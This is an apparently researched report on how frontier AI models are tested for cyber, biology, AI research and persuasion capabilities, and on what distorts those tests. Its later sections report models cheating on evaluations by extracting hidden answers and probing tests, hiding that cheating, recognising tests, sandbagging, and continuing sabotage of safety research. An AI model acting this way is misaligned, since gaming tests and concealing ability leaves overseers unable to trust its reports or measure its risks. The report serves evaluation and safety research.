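$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 2\%.$$

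If it passes, the same calculation gives 32%, which is higher than before but far from proof.

Ruling out a dangerous capability depends heavily on elicitation. Suppose the harness is poor, or the model is sandbagging, so that a capable model would pass only 60% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 17%, so the testers learn almost nothing. A test still establishes only a lower bound on what the model can do, but a model that fails an easy task after serious effort to make it succeed is unlikely to manage a much harder one.

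Developers and governments can base a safety argument on a model's failure at easy tests of a dangerous capability. In November 2024 AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument, used to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Once models pass the easy tests, as they already have in cybersecurity, the argument no longer works and evaluators need more realistic tasks.

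### A simulated network attack

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two ways a model could make cyberattacks worse. The model could help a human attacker or carry out the whole attack itself. The report uses capture-the-flag challenges to test the first and longer attack scenarios to test the second. The challenges measure help to a human only indirectly, because in these tests an AI agent works alone and nobody observes whether a person does better with it.

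Individual challenges also don't test whether a model can link many steps together. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

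A small improvement at each step makes a large difference over 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each one would finish about 30% of its runs, and a model with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. Each run in the table had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

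| Model | Results published | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The gap between 3 and 6 complete runs is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The Cooling Tower result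 makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the later checkpoint as much stronger. Epoch adds that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people saw little difference between the two models.

By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the network, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, according to CAISI (2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. AISI's July chart ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The testers had disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards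 didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

All these models faced a much easier target than a typical large company's network. The test begins after the attacker has already gained access to the network, and its builders made sure it could be completed. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself once it had access.

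The absence of defenders also affects what a low success rate means. A model that finishes one run in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A one-in-ten success rate is therefore serious against a neglected network, but on a monitored network an early attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones harder.

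The test can also make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. Evaluators also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. For example, the earlier checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, a network AISI built to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching those systems, so its failure couldn't rule out an ability to attack them.

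A second test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gave a different impression of Kimi K3. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. So the model could sometimes get through a network of planted weaknesses but could not complete an attack on a modern browser. Either test alone would have given a misleading idea of its ability.

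Evaluators are running out of undefended targets that are hard enough. Only six of AISI's narrower cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI is adding active defenders to its simulations, a change that RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for. RAND's researchers also saw one model save time and money by exploiting a different model's progress on a system. Evaluators would not see this in a test that starts every model on a clean network.

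### Real software and a real threshold

Testers can also make the test harder by leaving out the planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, the company's set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. The model gets a goal that testers can verify, such as reading protected data, but no known path to it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

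| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the predictions were evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for models. The total is still informative because the challenges involved real products. Astra found several zero-days, flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about, including one in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. A success like this can show that a model has a dangerous capability, because finding and exploiting a real weakness is the step that the evaluators were worried about.

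Even so, some test conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine with the browser's sandbox turned off. The sandbox confines a successful attack, so an attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape it. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning those with strong protections.

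OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company judged Astra to have met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the flaws or their solutions in training (contamination). OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

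OpenAI and Irregular reached different conclusions partly because they used different targets and because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The published evidence also doesn't settle whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. Its decision seems reasonable, since a mistaken Critical rating means delay and extra safeguards, while a mistaken lower rating could give attackers the capability.

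### Biology in writing and in the laboratory

Evaluators can let a model attack real software and then report the flaws it finds, but they can't let anyone make a real biological weapon. They rely on substitute tests instead, and the results depend greatly on how closely the test resembles laboratory work.

Models do best on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on computer-based tasks that require both biology and programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts on these too. However, both tests measure the model alone, and a novice using it might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

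*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models improve novices' accuracy. Novices in one condition could use several models, while those in the other could use only ordinary internet resources. They worked on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three.

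The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. The sample was also small. Ten people without a science or engineering background did most of the written tasks, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with such a background typically did one programming task each. But an effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, and it makes the results from a physical laboratory more surprising.

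*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

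The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, in that sequence, and the last was another measurement task. Staff gave everyone a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

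Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

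Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues used more of the data by fitting a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. The model estimates that, on a new task of the same general type, people with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range, and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

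This estimate is post hoc: Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the data. Doing this can lead researchers, even unintentionally, to settle on a method that gives an interesting answer. It is reassuring that several other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar combined estimates. The model could estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, when the actual ratio was 0.79, because it combines tasks and uses success at growing cells as evidence about the later tasks, for which there was little data. That is sensible if AI helps with all the tasks in much the same way. There is reason to doubt that it does, because participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the AI models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

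The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. People who get further before time runs out might finish with a few more months, which a determined attacker would have.

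The trial does provide decent evidence against a very large effect. The upper end of its credible interval is 2.62, just under the 2.63 at the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval for written and computer-based tasks. The comparison is rough because the two ratios measure different things in different people, but similar models from the same year helped far more with those tasks than with laboratory work. Some of the necessary skill is probably easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

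The result may not apply to 2026, because models are now much stronger and people are more used to working with them. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though uploading more images didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, especially if someone connects a model to tools that automate laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* includes an early example, in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot assemble DNA. A robot like that could partly make up for the lack of practical skill that held back the novices.

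Even complete success in the trial would not have meant that a participant could make a weapon, because participants had help that an attacker would not have. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks, and simplified some of them.

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller study by the developer Reflection, but it can't replace a laboratory trial. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using Reflection's Beam and others using Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it also cited the small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons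 to call the result inconclusive. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps beyond an internet search. Reflection says that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### AI research

The worry about AI research is less direct. If models could do the work of AI researchers, capabilities might advance faster than anyone could test them or build safeguards. The limited number of skilled researchers holds back that progress, so evaluators test models on a piece of those researchers' work.

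In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to speed up code used to train an AI model. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task is easy to score because a computer can time the result, and the score has no fixed maximum. But the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code left. A 52-fold speed-up also doesn't make research 52 times as fast. If running code took up half of a project and everything else stayed the same, the whole project would be just under twice as fast.

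Research also involves deciding what to test and whether the results support a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

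Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer strictly. The combination of results is still believable because it fits METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. The speed-up task is therefore easier than what a threshold based on fully automated research requires. Failing it would have been reassuring, but passing it doesn't show whether a model can fully automate research.

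A test labelled "AI R&D" may not measure research ability. Liu and colleagues use the label for tests of whether agents, as they modify themselves, pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own memory or make and reuse malicious tools. A model could have these tendencies without being good at research. The same report has separate tests for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines.

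### Persuasion

A persuasive model could help a fraudster or propagandist, who otherwise has to find and pay skilled persuaders, so the obvious comparison is with skilled humans. Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, made this comparison in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

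The donations are especially informative because people can report a change of opinion to please a researcher, while giving money costs them something. Donating is also unusually close to the harm being studied, since fraudsters try to get people to give them money. But a real campaign has to get people's attention first, whereas participants in an experiment have already agreed to take part. Persuading someone to give to a good cause may also be easier than persuading them to do something they would regret.

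Experiments with people are slow, so some evaluators test persuasion on other models instead. Liu and colleagues measured how far one language model could shift another's stated opinions, and found that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which cut the shift by up to 62%. This kind of test is cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But a model's stated opinions may shift for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person, so evaluators need to check the test's rankings against experiments with people before using them to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

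## Why can the same model score differently in two tests?

A score depends on the conditions of the test as well as on the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a model's expected success rate as

$$A(M, \pi;\ D, I, E, H, B).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\pi$ is the protocol for how the model may use its attempts, $D$ is the set of tasks, $I$ is the information available to the model, $E$ is the environment it works in, $H$ is the harness and $B$ is the budget. Two testers can get different scores from the same model on the same tasks because they chose a different harness or budget. Luck also adds some variation. The model can distort the result as well, by cheating to get a higher score or by underperforming on purpose.

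### The harness

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a model's result. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens the record of the game when that gets too long (compaction).

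| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

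OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

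The Standard score is fairer for comparing developers because every model gets the same interface. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. However, the comparison that spread most widely, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake.

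An identical harness can still suit one developer's models better than another's. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, but this needs independent confirmation. If it is right, Astra's large lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness mostly reflects how well each model performs with limited memory, and the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between them once both have better memory.

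ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score is usually more relevant, since an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

### Elicitation and budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's score depends on the computing power and number of attempts it gets. The researchers, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. They gave each model a much larger token budget than usual and let it submit up to 999 answers per run. The table gives the average gains in points. The gains in the two columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

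| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
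| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little with a larger computing budget, partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores rose by almost nothing with a budget more than 600 times as large, so extra computing power doesn't always help. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

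Whether it is fair to allow repeated submissions depends on whether the model's users can tell if an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. Someone who asks a model an expert question usually can't tell which of a dozen answers is right, so the larger gain exaggerates how useful the model is. But a hacker finds out immediately whether an attack worked, so a test of hacking ability should allow many attempts.

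Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A test that keeps the same small budget for years can therefore miss some of the progress between models, which is already a problem in cybersecurity. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

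AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If a doubling adds 3 points, for example, gaining 15 points takes 32 times the budget. Evaluators can't keep doubling the budget forever, so AISI recommends plotting success against budget to see whether the curve is still rising at the limit. The curve was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on capture-the-flag tasks.

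More computing power doesn't make up for a bad harness, and a single team of testers may not think of the best one. Palisade Research has tried to address this by holding hacking competitions in which many teams enter AI agents. *AI vs Human* (Hack The Box, 2025) describes one it organised with the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, a 48-hour contest between AI agents and human hackers with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The Decoder reported that in a second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, agents had a 50% chance of solving tasks that took the top 1% of human teams about 1.3 hours. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) concluded that agents could reliably solve challenges that take a median human participant an hour or less.

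A competition makes the result depend less on one tester's skill. But it is a poor way to measure how much elicitation adds, because the agents can differ in their models as well as their harnesses. The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues are better for that because they changed the conditions and kept the models the same.

All of this explains why a weak effort gives only a lower bound. A model's capability on a set of tasks is the best success rate it could reach with any protocol, harness and budget, and testers try only a few of them:

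$$A(M,\pi;\ D,I,E,H,B)\ \le\ \max_{\pi',H',B'} A(M,\pi';\ D,I,E,H',B').$$

Better elicitation can close the gap between the two sides of the inequality, but testers can't know that they have closed it completely. The inequality also assumes that the model solves the tasks honestly and that the testers know its true success rate. In practice, a measured score can be too high because of cheating or luck.

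### Cheating

METR (2026) encountered cheating when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to check its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

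The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

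METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion is less independent than a normal METR measurement.

Models from more than one developer also cheat on tests other than METR's. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it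 cheated.

These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI searches the records of each run for cheating using a language model, which can miss cases. Staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated these results. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, so evaluators need to check what the models did.

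According to METR, the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating. But in some of AISI's runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### Chance

A model may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, and a different selection of tasks would give a different average. If testers run a model $k$ times on each of $n$ tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

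$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{nk}},$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance in the model's success rate between tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

This is a serious limitation for the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours or longer. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of tasks of that length, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. METR saw a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. Then $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is 1/6 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/12. With five tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 22 percentage points. Six runs of each task would reduce it to 19 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 18. Fifty tasks with one run each would reduce it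 to 7.

METR therefore needs long tasks much more than it needs more runs, but long tasks are expensive to build and to time with human experts. This shortage is one reason its intervals are wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. AISI also has only a few human completion times for its six longest cyber tasks. The trend across models is more stable than the individual values. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

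Repeated runs can still show how consistent a model is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses 60,000 runs by AI agents, recommends reporting two measures alongside the average: pass@k, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of them. The two differed by up to 24.9 percentage points. Pass@k is the better guide to what an attacker with many tries could do, while pass^k matters more to a company that needs a model to work every time.

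Evaluators often run every task the same number of times, even when the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops early where more runs would add little. The tester first chooses how precise the result needs to be. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for the success rate, from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$, and stops when

$$\theta_U - \theta_L < \delta.$$

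With $\delta = 0.05$, testing stops once the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies this rule to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks. Testing also stops if the interval around the estimate has almost stopped narrowing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

Stopping early is risky when a model succeeds very rarely, because the evaluators may be looking for a single success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with $\delta$. The interval then has to be less than 1 percentage point wide, instead of the usual 5.

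*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. The savings would probably be much smaller for long hacking tasks, since few evaluators can afford ten runs of each. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so they didn't test the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch examined separately. Evaluators can use the compute they save on uncertain results or larger token budgets, but the tool can't make up for a lack of tasks.

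### Evaluation awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two ways. *Unprompted* awareness is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. *Prompted* awareness is how well it can tell a test from real use when asked.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read that model's reasoning, so its 0% isn't comparable with the other rates.

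For the prompted measure, the researchers showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. They built a harness that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compared its transcripts with records of AISI staff using the real product. On ordinary tasks the models could hardly tell the difference, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because they were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

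Making the software and simulated users more realistic solves only part of the problem, because it is hard to disguise a task that a model would rarely see in normal use. Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion may not always invalidate a test, because the model would probably be suspicious of the same task in real use too.

Evaluation awareness can also increase during training. In September 2025, the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. In April 2026, AISI's follow-up study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reported that all four Claude models tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. Agents can also find clues in the computer they are running on. When AISI put an open-source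 agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment, it identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. This was a cautious decision, since the frequency of such mentions does not show whether awareness changes what a model does. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned a possible test and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

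Better evidence comes from changing a model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity. This reduced the behaviour associated with recognising a test and made the output more like what the model produces in real use. So awareness can affect results, at least in some models, but a model that notices a test isn't necessarily hiding what it can do.

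### Sandbagging

To show that a model is sandbagging, researchers have to establish both that it could have done better and that it held back deliberately. In one method, described in *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers tell a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation will lead to its modification, and that it should secretly underperform. They then give it the same harmless tasks with and without a note saying that the tasks belong to a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery". If the model does worse with the note, the tasks themselves can't explain the difference.

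*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a method that psychologists use to detect patients who fake memory problems. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in 5,000 tests, so such a score strongly suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told the small language models in the experiment to underperform, the models tended to favour a particular position in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. That doesn't push the score below chance if the right answers are spread evenly.

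Testers can shuffle the answer options to check whether a model strongly prefers one position, a clue that it may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weaker one. Researchers can also try to recover the hidden ability, for example by adding random noise to the model, which has worked in some experiments. In December 2025, AISI compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team tries to find behaviour that another has concealed. No method is yet reliable enough to rule out sandbagging by a capable model.

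Most of the evidence that models can sandbag comes from experiments in which researchers told them to. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some frontier models strategically underperformed without such an instruction, as part of wider scheming. AISI's tests of the Claude models are more reassuring but address a different problem. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between hiding a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions and putting less effort into work that matters for safety, such as looking for security flaws. AISI tested for the latter, so its results are only weak evidence of whether a model would hide its hacking skills.

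Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the ones people reviewed were all false alarms. The April 2026 study used 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. AISI also had models take over tasks in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user. A model would rarely inherit such a task in practice, and AISI considers these results less direct evidence of what a model would do on its own.

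The evidence that models notice tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they hide ability without being told to. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol even suggests the opposite, because the model was breaking rules to get a higher score. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

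## What do the developers' own evaluation teams do?

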